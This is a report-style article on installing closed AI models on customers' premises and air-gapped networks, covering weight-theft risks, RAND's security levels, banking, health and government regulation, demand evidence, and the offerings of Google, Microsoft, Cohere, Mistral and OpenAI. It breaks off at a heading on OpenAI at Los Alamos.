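# On-premises and air-gapped deployment of closed AI models

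## What it means to run a closed model on the customer's premises

On-premises deployment of a closed AI model means that a developer installs a proprietary model on machines in a customer's own facility without publishing it to anyone else. Most customers instead send their questions over the internet to a data center that the developer owns or rents. Some organizations with sensitive data want the model installed on-site, and a few want it on a network with no outside connection. This keeps the customer's data in its own facility, but it leaves a working copy of the developer's product on computers that the developer does not control and often cannot see.

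### The basic terms

These models are neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between those units. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. The final weights are stored as files of numbers, and whoever has those files can run the model. Running the model to turn an input into an output is called inference.

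*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, explains that model weights deserve more protection than almost anything else a developer owns because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and computing power for inference. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

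A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights, unlike an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers often define closed models slightly differently. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), for example, equates them with "hosted access", where outsiders can only send queries to a model that someone else runs. That definition works well enough as long as unpublished weights never leave the developer's servers, but it doesn't cover on-premises deployment, where the weights are still unpublished but are stored in another organization's building.

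Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, defend the arrangement as a middle path between hosted access, which requires customers to trust the developer with their data, and open release, which gives the model to everyone, including people who would misuse it. They argue that running a closed model on the customer's own machines avoids both problems, but acknowledge that it shifts the risk to the developer, who loses control over how the customer uses the model and faces a greater danger of theft.

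An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the developer. Many on-premises systems are not air-gapped and keep a link that lets the vendor monitor and repair them. In an air-gapped system, staff bring in new software on a portable drive. The air gap stops most attacks that arrive over the internet, but RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal model weights includes gaining digital access to air-gapped networks. It also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

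### Four arrangements

The term "on-premises" refers to the machine's location and gives little indication of who can log in to it, though access matters more than location for the safety of the weights. Most products on sale use one of four arrangements.

In the familiar arrangement, developer-hosted access, the developer runs the model and sees what passes through it. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, states in its *Enterprise Data Commitments* that it logs and monitors use of its hosted platform, and that its staff may review prompts and outputs when they detect possible misuse.

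At the other end, the developer supplies the model as a package, and the customer's own administrators run it on the customer's hardware. Cohere's *Private deployments* advertises that the company has "zero access" to the data these customers process, which also means that Cohere cannot see misuse. Customers also gain control over copies. Cohere's *Single Container on Private Clouds* tells them that they can replicate the package anywhere they want once they have downloaded it.

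In an intermediate arrangement, the vendor's staff run hardware in the customer's data center, usually over a network link. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* offers Gemini models this way, inside the customer's network.

A sealed appliance arrives with the model inside, and the customer can send it queries but has no administrator access. The vendor's technicians don't need to log in day to day, so the design suits an air-gapped site. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a product like this, a Dell-built machine with eight Nvidia processors.

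The table gives the usual division of control. Individual contracts depart from it. "Keys" here means the secret codes that unlock encrypted weights.

| Arrangement | Who holds the machine | Administrator access | Keys | Logs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted access | The developer, or a cloud company it rents from | The developer | The developer | The developer keeps them | The developer makes them whenever it likes |
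| Software the customer administers | The customer | The customer | Any key must reach the customer's machine, where its administrators can look for it | The customer keeps them | The developer issues them; the customer decides whether to install them |
| Hardware on site that the vendor administers | The customer houses it | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor sees system logs; access to prompts depends on the contract | The vendor installs them |
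| Sealed appliance | The customer houses it | Not the customer | Inside the hardware, or with the vendor until the machine passes a check | They stay on site unless the customer sends them out | The vendor prepares them; the customer loads them |

Vendors' labels are a poor guide to which row a product belongs in. Shirodkar (2025), the Google executive responsible for Distributed Cloud, called it "fully managed" and said it came in both connected and air-gapped versions. Yet Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the air-gapped version as letting customers host, control and manage the infrastructure themselves. The document does not specify who holds the encryption keys or the highest administrator rights, so a buyer or regulator would have to ask.

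Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists a mixed case, private deployment in a cloud, alongside private deployment on premises. In the cloud version, the customer administers the software on machines rented from a third company, so two parties other than Cohere control the systems that hold the weights.

### Why control of the machine matters so much

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the right key. A developer can encrypt the weights while they travel to the customer and while they are stored on disk. But to answer a question, the software has to fetch the key, decrypt the weights and load them into the processors' memory. The processors need the actual numbers because they produce each token of the answer by combining the input with the weights, layer by layer. Methods of computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Huang and colleagues note their high computational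 overhead.

A machine that can answer queries holds the model's weights in usable form, and here that machine belongs to the customer or at least sits in its building. Ordinary encryption assumes that whoever holds the key is not the person it is meant to keep out, but on the customer's premises they may be the same person.

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that cloud platform administrators with full rights can inspect a machine's raw memory and extract model weights from it. The warning also applies on the customer's premises, because the customer's system administrator has the same powers over the customer's own server.

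Withholding the administrator password helps, but the customer still has the physical machine. Huang and colleagues point to attacks that recover a model by monitoring the connections between a computer's components, or through side channels, which are signals the hardware gives off as it works, such as its timing or power use. These attacks take far more skill than copying a file, and they require time alone with the equipment, which the customer has and most other attackers do not. Sealed appliances try to protect against both administrator access and physical access, partly with confidential computing, which uses processor features to keep data in memory hidden from the machine's operator.

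Distillation copies a model without access to its weights. Someone sends the model a very large number of queries and trains a second model to imitate the answers. Developers who host their own models face this too, but they can count queries and cut off an account that sends too many. That defense weakens or disappears when the model runs on the customer's premises. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises on-premises Gemini as free of limits and tracking, which for an honest customer means a predictable bill.

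The same kind of danger exists on the developer's own servers, which also hold usable weights in memory and have staff with administrator rights. On the customer's premises, however, the developer no longer chooses those staff, monitors the network or controls who enters the server room.

### Who might take the weights

**The customer** has the best access of anyone and, in most cases, the least reason to publish the model. A bank that pays for a model can already run it, so its temptations are likely to be smaller, such as running the model on more machines than it paid for, using it after the license ends, or retraining it to remove restrictions. It also has a contract and a reputation to lose. Still, no technical safeguard on the site can work unless it works against the customer, because the customer controls the environment it runs in.

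An employee of the customer, such as an administrator, may have nearly all of the customer's access without sharing its caution. The experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND observes that the weights of the largest models run to terabytes, and that this makes copying easier to notice or prevent. Size helps against a thief who must send the files out through a monitored network, but it helps less against someone standing beside the server, because a model small enough for one server will generally fit on a portable drive.

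**Outside criminal groups** break in by exploiting outdated software, using stolen passwords, or tricking staff. An air gap closes many of these routes, but not those that go through people, and RAND's catalog includes bribery and extortion. How much these groups can achieve depends mainly on the customer's security, which the developer can inspect before the sale but cannot check afterwards.

**The fourth possible thief is a state.** Intelligence agencies can do everything criminals can, and they also hold stocks of software flaws that no one else has found. RAND's list of attacks extends to armed break-ins and military takeover. Most of its analysis assumes a foreign country working in secret, but RAND warns that organizations will have a significantly harder time where the intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. That warning applies directly to a model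 installed abroad, where the local government may have legal authority over the building. Sometimes the government is also the customer, the first possible thief.

The four can also work together, for example when a state pays an employee. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

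### RAND's environments and security levels

RAND's 2024 report remains a common reference point for discussing how well a given site protects weights. It rests on a literature review and on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report considers five environments in which a model needs protection:

- training;
- research on trained models, such as further training for a particular purpose;
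- internal deployment, for the developer's own use;
- public deployment through an API, the interface through which outside software sends queries to a hosted model;
- on-premises deployment, "where a separate organization runs the model independently".

It then defines five security levels (SL), each by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop:

- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
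- **SL2** can likely stop most professional hackers who look for easy targets and make only a moderate effort against any one of them.
- **SL3** can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a group that takes in disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

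On RAND's scale, a customer's dishonest employee is an SL3 problem, and a foreign intelligence service is an SL4 or SL5 problem. The scale does not include the customer as an organization. It sorts attackers by their resources and skill, and a company that already has the machine on its premises needs little of either to attack it.

For each level, RAND also lists measures for AI developers to carry out on their own systems. At SL2 the organization logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and puts guards on its data centers. At SL3 even authorized staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. On a customer's premises, the customer has to do most of this work unless the developer can build it into the machine beforehand. A developer may therefore have one copy of the weights at SL3 on its own systems and another at SL1 in a customer's server room.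 RAND stresses that strength against one type of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a good air gap does not compensate for careless hiring.

RAND offered the levels as a tool for calibration and said they were not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now sets out requirements for data centers that aim to meet that level.

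## Why banks, hospitals and governments ask for it

The rules for banks and hospitals mostly allow them to use a cloud, although regulation is the usual explanation for putting a closed model on a customer's premises. These rules set conditions on audits, contracts and backup plans, some of which are easier to meet with a model on site. Rules on classified information are stricter and exclude ordinary internet services. Much of the remaining demand comes from customers who prefer to control their data and whether the service keeps running.

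### Banks

The main European law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their contracts with outside technology suppliers and is strictest about services that support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose loss would seriously harm the firm's finances or services. The articles on these contracts deal with audit, exit and dependence on particular suppliers, and don't require a bank to run anything on its own premises.

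The contract for a critical service must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. A developer that serves thousands of customers from the same data center has good reason to prefer this. When the model runs on the bank's site, the bank and its supervisor already have access to the building and staff, and often to the logs. They still have to ask the developer how it trained the model and how it handles security flaws. The developer, in turn, would want the same contract to give it a right to inspect the bank.

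For critical services, DORA also requires the bank to document, test and review an exit plan. The plan must cover a supplier that fails, a service that gets worse or a contract that ends, and set out how the bank would move to another supplier or bring the service in-house. The supplier must agree to keep working through a transition period. A closed model in the bank's server room is not fully in-house, because it still belongs to the developer and the bank normally loses the right to use it when the license ends. It does give the bank time if the developer's own data centers go down, because the local copy can keep answering questions, at least until a license check stops it or it becomes too outdated to use safely.

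Concentration risk is the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier. Before signing a contract for a critical service, a bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company for other critical services. If the supplier is outside the EU, the bank must also consider whether it can comply with EU data protection rules and whether the law is effectively enforced in the supplier's country. The contract must name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data. Running the model on site largely settles where the data is processed and stored, but it does little to make the supplier easier to replace, because a bank that has built its systems around one developer's model still depends on that developer.

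European regulators have responded to this dependence mainly by supervising the suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of technology companies that the EU's three financial authorities consider critical to the sector. The authorities drew on registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the list included 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and that regulators feared an outage at a supplier that many banks share.

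Under DORA, the authority overseeing a critical supplier can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations. If the supplier doesn't cooperate with its investigations, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year for financial firms to keep using it. Inspecting premises abroad is harder because the supplier has to consent and the foreign authority must not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

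OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a Paris conference in December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Even after designation, banks could still use these developers' hosted models and would remain responsible for managing their own risks.

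The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, follows the same approach in its July 2025 guide to cloud outsourcing. The ECB (2025) stressed that the guide is not legally binding and adds no requirements to DORA. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the risks that banks should weigh under the guide include difficulty in finding another provider, less visibility of the provider's own suppliers, and political instability in the country that the service comes from.

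Machado (2026), an ECB supervisor, applied this thinking to AI in a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*. He observed that generative AI often comes from a few suppliers and relies heavily on the cloud. His concerns included concentration, lock-in, confidentiality and exit. He wanted banks to rely less on cloud providers' proprietary technology and to have tested alternatives for critical services, and he described the ECB's approach as technology-neutral. A bank can satisfy all of this with a second cloud provider, so a vendor that tells banks DORA requires on-premises AI is overstating the law. A bank may still reasonably decide that a local model is easier to justify to its supervisor.

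### Hospitals

In the United States, the main health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, allows hospitals and insurers to use any kind of cloud, public or private, for patient data. They must first sign a business associate agreement with the cloud provider, a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data and requires it to protect the data. Both sides must also analyze the risks. The provider is directly liable under the law, even if it stores only encrypted records and doesn't have the key.

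HIPAA does not require the data to stay in the country either. Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud* explains that hospitals may use providers outside the United States if they assess the added risk.

An on-premises model can still simplify compliance. HHS defines a business associate as a company whose work for a hospital involves creating, receiving, maintaining or transmitting patient information. A developer that delivers a model and never receives patient data seems to fall outside that definition, so the hospital has one less agreement to negotiate and the developer avoids direct liability. This benefit could disappear if the developer's support staff log in remotely and see patient records. The hospital still has its own duties and must also secure the servers itself.

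European rules are stricter in places, but they also let hospitals host health data in the cloud rather than on their own premises. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats this data as especially sensitive, requires a contract with any company that processes it on a hospital's behalf, and restricts transfers outside the European Economic Area.

National laws add conditions. In France, a company that hosts health data for care providers needs an HDS certificate, which the large American clouds have obtained. A hospital that keeps its own patients' records on its own machines doesn't need one. German law lets hospitals use a cloud in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or in certain other countries with accepted data protection, if the provider has passed a security audit. A hospital in either country can avoid some of these conditions by running a model on site, but it can also lawfully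 use a certified cloud.

### Governments

Classified work is the clearest case of a legal need. Governments generally allow classified information only on networks approved for its level of secrecy, and they keep these networks separate from the public internet. Analysts therefore cannot use a model for this work if it is available only through the developer's ordinary service.

The security rules require isolation and vetted staff, but they don't require the agency to run the model itself. Amazon has operated a disconnected cloud for US intelligence agencies since 2014, and other large cloud companies now offer similar facilities. The developer can place its model in one of these, where cleared employees of a cloud company the developer already works with maintain the machines.

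Outside classified work, governments more often cite sovereignty, the principle that a country should keep control of its own data and essential services. One fear is that a foreign court or agency could order the supplier to disclose data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal order, even if they store the data abroad. Keeping data in Frankfurt therefore does not fully remove this risk if an American company runs the data center.

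On-premises deployment helps here only as far as it removes the supplier's access. If a ministry administers the software itself and sends no logs back, the supplier has no data to hand over. If the supplier manages the hardware over a network link, it may still have some control over the data, and lawyers could argue about how much. A government with this worry would be better served by the air-gapped version, or by software that its own staff administer.

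The other fear is that a supplier could cut off the service, by its own choice or on its government's orders. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court, but many European officials still took the episode as a warning. A domestic supplier can also disagree with its government over how the government may use a model, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

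A local copy protects a customer against a sudden shutdown, but the developer can still refuse to supply one. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) describes such a case. In late May 2026, the ECB summoned euro area banks to discuss the security risks posed by powerful AI models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, which can find flaws in software. The banks had no access to Mythos, and talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled. If a developer won't let a customer query a model on the developer's servers, it is unlikely to ship that customer the weights. A local copy can also become outdated if the developer stops sending updates or export controls forbid them.

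Companies that sell to governments stand to gain from these fears. Microsoft markets its disconnected products for "sovereign, classified or isolated environments" and offers large models on them to qualified customers. Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* calls the wider choice welcome but describes American cloud services as dubiously sovereign at best. Mistral AI, a French developer, argues in a policy paper that reliance on foreign technology exposes Europe to surveillance and strategic weakness, and calls for more demand for European AI, which would benefit Mistral. The legal exposure is real, but vendors' sales pages and policy papers are weak evidence of how many governments would pay to remove it.

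### How much demand there is

The best public evidence comes from bank supervisors, who have no product to sell. Most of their figures measure how many banks use AI, wherever the models run. Machado reported in February 2026 that more than 85% of the large banks in the ECB's annual data collection used AI in some form. By October, nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Both figures count a bank that sends every question to a public cloud the same as one with its own servers, so neither is evidence of a large market for on-premises models.

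The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes three- to four-hour meetings that ECB staff held with 13 banks from nine countries between May and August 2025, mainly about credit scoring and fraud detection. Most of the banks had developed their models for these tasks themselves, but they often ran them on a cloud provider's machines. None used generative AI for either task.

The ECB listed self-hosted language models as an "emerging practice" among banks, along with the use of a European model supplier. Its examples of self-hosting included private clouds, which may still run on another company's hardware. The ECB selected banks that used AI for credit or fraud detection and relied on what they reported, so its workshops can't show how common self-hosting is across the industry. Still, the banks at the workshops had sensitive data and the skill to build their own models, and they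 were often content to run those models in a cloud.

An older survey, the European Banking Authority's *Special topic*, covers the choice more directly. It draws on questionnaires that EU banks answered in 2024. Around 40% of the banks were using general-purpose AI, which includes language models. Most of the surveyed banks used outside suppliers' models or systems, mainly over cloud connections to large developers. A smaller share ran outside models on their own servers, and only a few built their own models. Banks that chose on-premises deployment liked the greater control, while others lacked the staff and technical skills for it.

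More than half of the banks told the EBA that they planned to invest no more than 0.25% of their equity in general-purpose AI, and about a fifth planned to invest more. These amounts combine cloud services and local systems, so they don't show how much banks planned to spend on-premises.

The survey is two years old, and banks have adopted much more generative AI since then, but it suggests that on-premises deployment began as a minority choice in one of the most heavily regulated industries. The supervisors' figures cover only banks. Intelligence agencies, which may have the strongest need, rarely publish what they run.

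### The case for staying in the cloud

A regulated firm can have good reasons to leave the model in the cloud. The ECB (2025) acknowledges in its outsourcing guide that cloud services are more cost efficient and easier to scale than a bank's internal systems, and that cloud providers use the latest security technology. A small hospital with two administrators is unlikely to protect its server room as well as a large cloud company protects a data center. If the hospital moves a model on site to keep patient data safe, both the data and the model's weights may end up less secure.

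The strongest argument for on-premises deployment is that a shared cloud creates a shared point of failure. A bank with its own servers can keep running through an outage that stops its competitors. But some of the shared risk comes from the model itself, so banks that install the same closed model on separate servers still share its blind spots. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports on ECB research from November 2026, which found that the same technology could expose financial firms to common risks even when they used it for different tasks.

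### The open-weight alternative

A customer that needs a local model can often run an open-weight one on an air-gapped network, which keeps every prompt on site. The developer can't switch the model off, and a foreign court can't obtain prompts from a developer that never receives them. A bank's exit plan is also simpler, because the bank can keep the files and hire another company to maintain the system, as long as the model's license allows it. Nobody has to guard the weights against theft, so the customer can inspect and modify the model without working around the developer's protections.

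The EBA found that banks already appeared to be combining outside suppliers' open-source models with cloud services and other approaches in 2024. A bank can use an open-weight model for its most confidential documents and send less sensitive work to a stronger model in the cloud.

With open weights, the customer takes on more of the work of testing, updating and securing the system, and the EBA's survey suggests that many banks lack the staff for it. A government may also distrust a model from a rival country, since having the weights doesn't reveal everything the model learned in training. A closed-model vendor can offer support and accept some contractual responsibility, although other companies also sell support for open-weight models.

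The remaining reason to install a closed model is performance. If an open-weight model can summarize a bank's contracts or search a ministry's files well enough, a better closed model adds little, and its developer risks having it stolen for a modest sale. The case for a closed model on site is much stronger when the open-weight model fails at the work and the law or the customer's own policy rules out a cloud. Before buying, customers can test whether an open-weight model is good enough by trying it on their own work and their own machines.

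## How a closed model is delivered and installed

When an open-weight model isn't good enough and a cloud is ruled out, the developer has to install a closed model on the customer's premises. Delivery works much as it does for other expensive business software. The two sides sign a contract, someone buys suitable machines, and the files arrive by download or courier. Vendors differ in who does this work and in how much of the finished system the customer's staff can open. They publish a good deal about installation, less about updates, and very little about what happens to the weights when the deployment ends.

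### Choosing the customer and the machine

The developer first has to decide whether to trust the customer with a copy of the model, and vendors disclose little about how they decide. Microsoft restricts its large models for disconnected sites to "qualified customers", but Phillips's February 2026 announcement for the company, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, does not explain what a customer needs to qualify. Cohere says that it sends the components once the customer has signed the contract and that setup typically takes less than a day. OpenAI announced an agreement with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in January 2025 and delivered the model weights about four months later, in May.

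At this stage, a cautious developer would ask who owns the building, who will have administrator access, and which government could demand the machine.

A model can answer quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. According to Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available*, Cohere's workplace assistant, North, can run on as few as two GPUs.

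Google is much stricter about hardware. The fullest public account of an installation covers the connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which keeps a network link to Google. The customer must buy the machine before ordering the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies one model of Dell server, including its power cords, with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and two terabytes of ordinary memory. The server weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts. Each GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.1 terabytes. That memory has to hold both the model's weights and the conversations in progress.

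Google Cloud warns that the software does not run on any other configuration. This is probably partly for security, because only certain processors have the features that hide a model from the machine's owner. The customer also has to send Google the server's service tag, identification codes for most of its drives, and the keys to an Intel service that verifies the processors. Google therefore knows which machine will run the model before installing anything.

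The customer then tests the server by installing a temporary operating system and running a checking program from Google with full administrator rights. The check takes up to 15 minutes and produces a report. The customer must send this report to Google before booking a visit from a Google technician, who installs Google's software over the temporary system. The customer has sole control of the machine until that visit, so Google relies on its checks to reveal any tampering.

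### Moving the files and starting the model

A connected system can download the model. Google requires a connection of at least one gigabit per second, so even a model that filled all 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory would download in about two and a half hours.

Someone has to carry the files across an air gap. In a careful transfer, the developer encrypts them and adds a digital signature, which lets the recipient check who made the files and whether anyone has altered them. The customer's staff download the files onto a drive using a connected computer, or a courier brings them on a drive. Security staff scan the drive for malicious software, check the signature and copy the files onto the isolated network. The decryption key should travel separately, so that anyone who steals the drive can't read the files.

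Cohere leaves most of the delivery and installation to the customer. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer receives a license ID that serves as both username and password for an online store of software packages. The customer's staff use the ID to download a container, a package that holds a program and nearly everything it needs to run. They then copy the container into a similar store inside the air-gapped network, using whatever procedure the site requires.

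The license ID controls the download, but Cohere's published example of the command that starts the model includes neither the license ID nor a decryption key. If Cohere encrypts the weights, a container that runs without a network must already include whatever it needs to decrypt them, and the customer's administrators can reach it there. Individual contracts may add protections that the public guide leaves out, but the standard procedure appears to include few technical barriers to a customer accessing the weights.

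OpenAI relied on physical security to deliver the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Vox doesn't mention whether the files were encrypted. The guards and briefcases protected the weights in transit, but once the weights were on the supercomputer, their security depended mainly on the laboratory.

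Starting a model can be the easiest part of installation. In Cohere's example for Embed v4, a model that turns text into numbers for search, the administrator runs one command, waits five to ten seconds, and sends a test query. For larger systems that spread work over several machines, Cohere provides a template, which an air-gapped customer has to edit so that it fetches the container from the internal network.

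Gemini takes longer to start because Google requires checks first. After the technician's visit, the customer turns on the necessary Google Cloud services, sets up a billing account, gives staff their permissions and creates an endpoint, the network address where other programs send requests. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the processor encrypts. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware sends a signed statement about the software it is running.

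Google repeats the check for as long as the model is in use. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This gives Google strong control over its weights, but a customer with the connected version can keep using the model for only half an hour during an outage or after a cutoff.

### Updates and retirement

An update may be a small fix to the surrounding software or a complete new set of weights. The connected version of Gemini can receive either over the internet, and Google manages the software, so the customer has little to do.

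A Cohere customer can update by repeating the original installation procedure with a newer container. Updating Google's air-gapped appliance, a portable machine for remote sites, takes more work. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* instructs the customer's staff to download the files from Google's online storage to a laptop that meets set requirements, then update the device from that laptop. The laptop becomes a regular route across the air gap, so the customer has to guard it as carefully as the appliance. Sites that must inspect everything they bring in have a reason to install updates in batches, which leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

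Retirement is the least publicly documented stage of a deployment. Google's installation guide ends once the customer has created endpoints. The closest thing to a removal instruction is in Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025), which tells customers to contact Google to disable a project or service on the machine. Google could presumably end a deployment by refusing attestation, which would stop the model but leave encrypted files on the drives.

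Google's parts list specifies self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store with a key held inside the drive. Resetting the drive destroys that key and makes the contents unreadable within seconds, without overwriting 15 terabytes. The list also includes a Dell service that lets customers keep failed drives instead of returning them. A hospital would want this for its patient records, but old drives with encrypted parts of the model may then accumulate at the customer's site.

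Containers are harder to retire because the customer may have copied a Cohere container to several servers and a backup system, and somebody has to find and delete every copy. Without access to the customer's network, Cohere would have to take the customer's word that every copy was deleted. Weights on a classified system are unlikely to go back to the developer, because secure facilities generally keep or destroy storage that has held secrets.

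### Google: two versions of Gemini

When Google announced its plan in April 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to become available for on-premises use. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable product for their latest models. The claim holds for products that ordinary companies could order, but OpenAI had already agreed to install a model at Los Alamos.

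Google released the air-gapped version of Gemini for general use in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The connected version was only a preview. Its first release notes warned that installing a model could sometimes fail and that certain access keys expired after 14 days.

In the connected version, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies, installs and manages the software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware. The customer holds the drives but isn't supposed to be able to read the weights, because the model runs in a confidential virtual machine.

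Google also promises that the customer's data stays on the premises, but the customer's firewall must allow the machine to connect to several Google services, including a "recitation check service". In Google's hosted models, recitation checks look for answers that repeat existing text too closely. The installation guide does not explain what the machine sends to this service, so a customer with strict data rules should find out before signing.

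The documentation lists one model for the connected version, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google made that model generally available on its hosted service in June 2025, and the local preview followed within about three months. By October 2026, Google Cloud was using Gemini 3.5 Flash in one of its hosted data tools, but the connected version's release notes still listed nothing after the original preview. If those notes are up to date, the local model is more than a full generation behind. Flash is also the faster and cheaper line of Gemini models, while the press coverage in April 2025 was about the more capable 2.5 Pro.

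Google discloses less about the air-gapped version. Google Cloud describes it as Google-engineered hardware and software that runs entirely within the customer's boundary, in sizes from a rugged portable appliance to full data center racks. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says customers can have Google, a trusted partner or both operate the system, and can set requirements for the operators' citizenship and security clearance. Google staff with security clearances could therefore run the machines inside an intelligence agency's building, which would leave Google with much more control than the term "air-gapped" suggests.

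It is unclear which Gemini model these customers receive. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, the public list for the air-gapped version, contains only two embedding models, which are useful for searching documents but not for conversation. Google had announced Gemini for these systems, so the list is probably incomplete. A buyer would have to ask which version is on offer and how old it is.

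Other companies sell Gemini on these machines. Cirrascale (2026), a San Diego cloud company, announced connected and air-gapped versions in April 2026. It called them "on-premises", although according to the announcement the equipment is in Cirrascale's own data centers. The customer may get a private machine there, but Cirrascale, a third party, has physical custody of the weights.

### Microsoft: large models with no names

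Microsoft's February 2026 announcement covers Foundry Local, its software for running AI models on local machines. Phillips promised that customers could run large multimodal models, which handle material such as images as well as text, on their own hardware with no outside connection. Microsoft would support installation, updates and system health. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* adds that Foundry Local supports racks with AMD or Nvidia chips, and that Microsoft had no plans to support Maia 200, the chip it built for its own data centers.

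Neither Phillips nor ITPro named any of the large models, so it is impossible to tell from the launch which of them, if any, are closed. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's closed models through its public cloud. TechTarget reported in April 2025 that Microsoft's OpenAI service had no on-premises version, and nothing in the February announcement indicates that this has changed.

Microsoft might limit access to "qualified customers" to screen them before handing over valuable weights, or equally to restrict early sales to organizations with the right hardware, so the restriction doesn't show whether the models are closed. Microsoft already uses license files to control some smaller AI services on disconnected machines, which gives it some of the tools it would need to ship closed models. Until it names the models, Foundry Local is weak evidence that large closed models are spreading to customers'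 sites.

### Cohere and Mistral: the customer runs it

Cohere gives the customer the most control of any vendor here. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer buys the GPUs and servers, makes sure they are compatible, and manages the system, with guidance from Cohere. The container also includes tools for fine-tuning, or training the model further on the customer's own data, such as specialized documents.

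Cohere does not disclose how far its private models lag behind the hosted ones. In principle the delay could be short, because an air-gapped customer can copy any container available to it in the online store. Cohere has published the weights of some of its Command language models for non-commercial research, so stealing those models would reveal little about them, though a thief could still avoid paying for a commercial license.

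Mistral AI sells both open-weight and closed models. Mistral AI's *Deployment* says customers can run the open-weight models on compatible hardware, from a single GPU to a cluster of machines. It directs users of the commercial models to outside cloud providers or to Mistral Compute, the company's own computing service. By that account, customers would not normally install a closed Mistral model on their own servers.

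Mistral's enterprise products are harder to classify. Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS, or can I deploy it* offers a self-hosted version of the company's workplace assistant that runs entirely in the customer's environment. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* invites companies to ask about a self-hosted version of AI Studio, its platform for building and running AI applications. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' legal terms, also lists a separate set of Mistral terms for installations on customers' infrastructure. Mistral's descriptions don't specify whether these products contain closed models, open-weight models or a mixture, so a self-hosted Mistral product should not count as a closed deployment without more evidence.

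### OpenAI at Los Alamos

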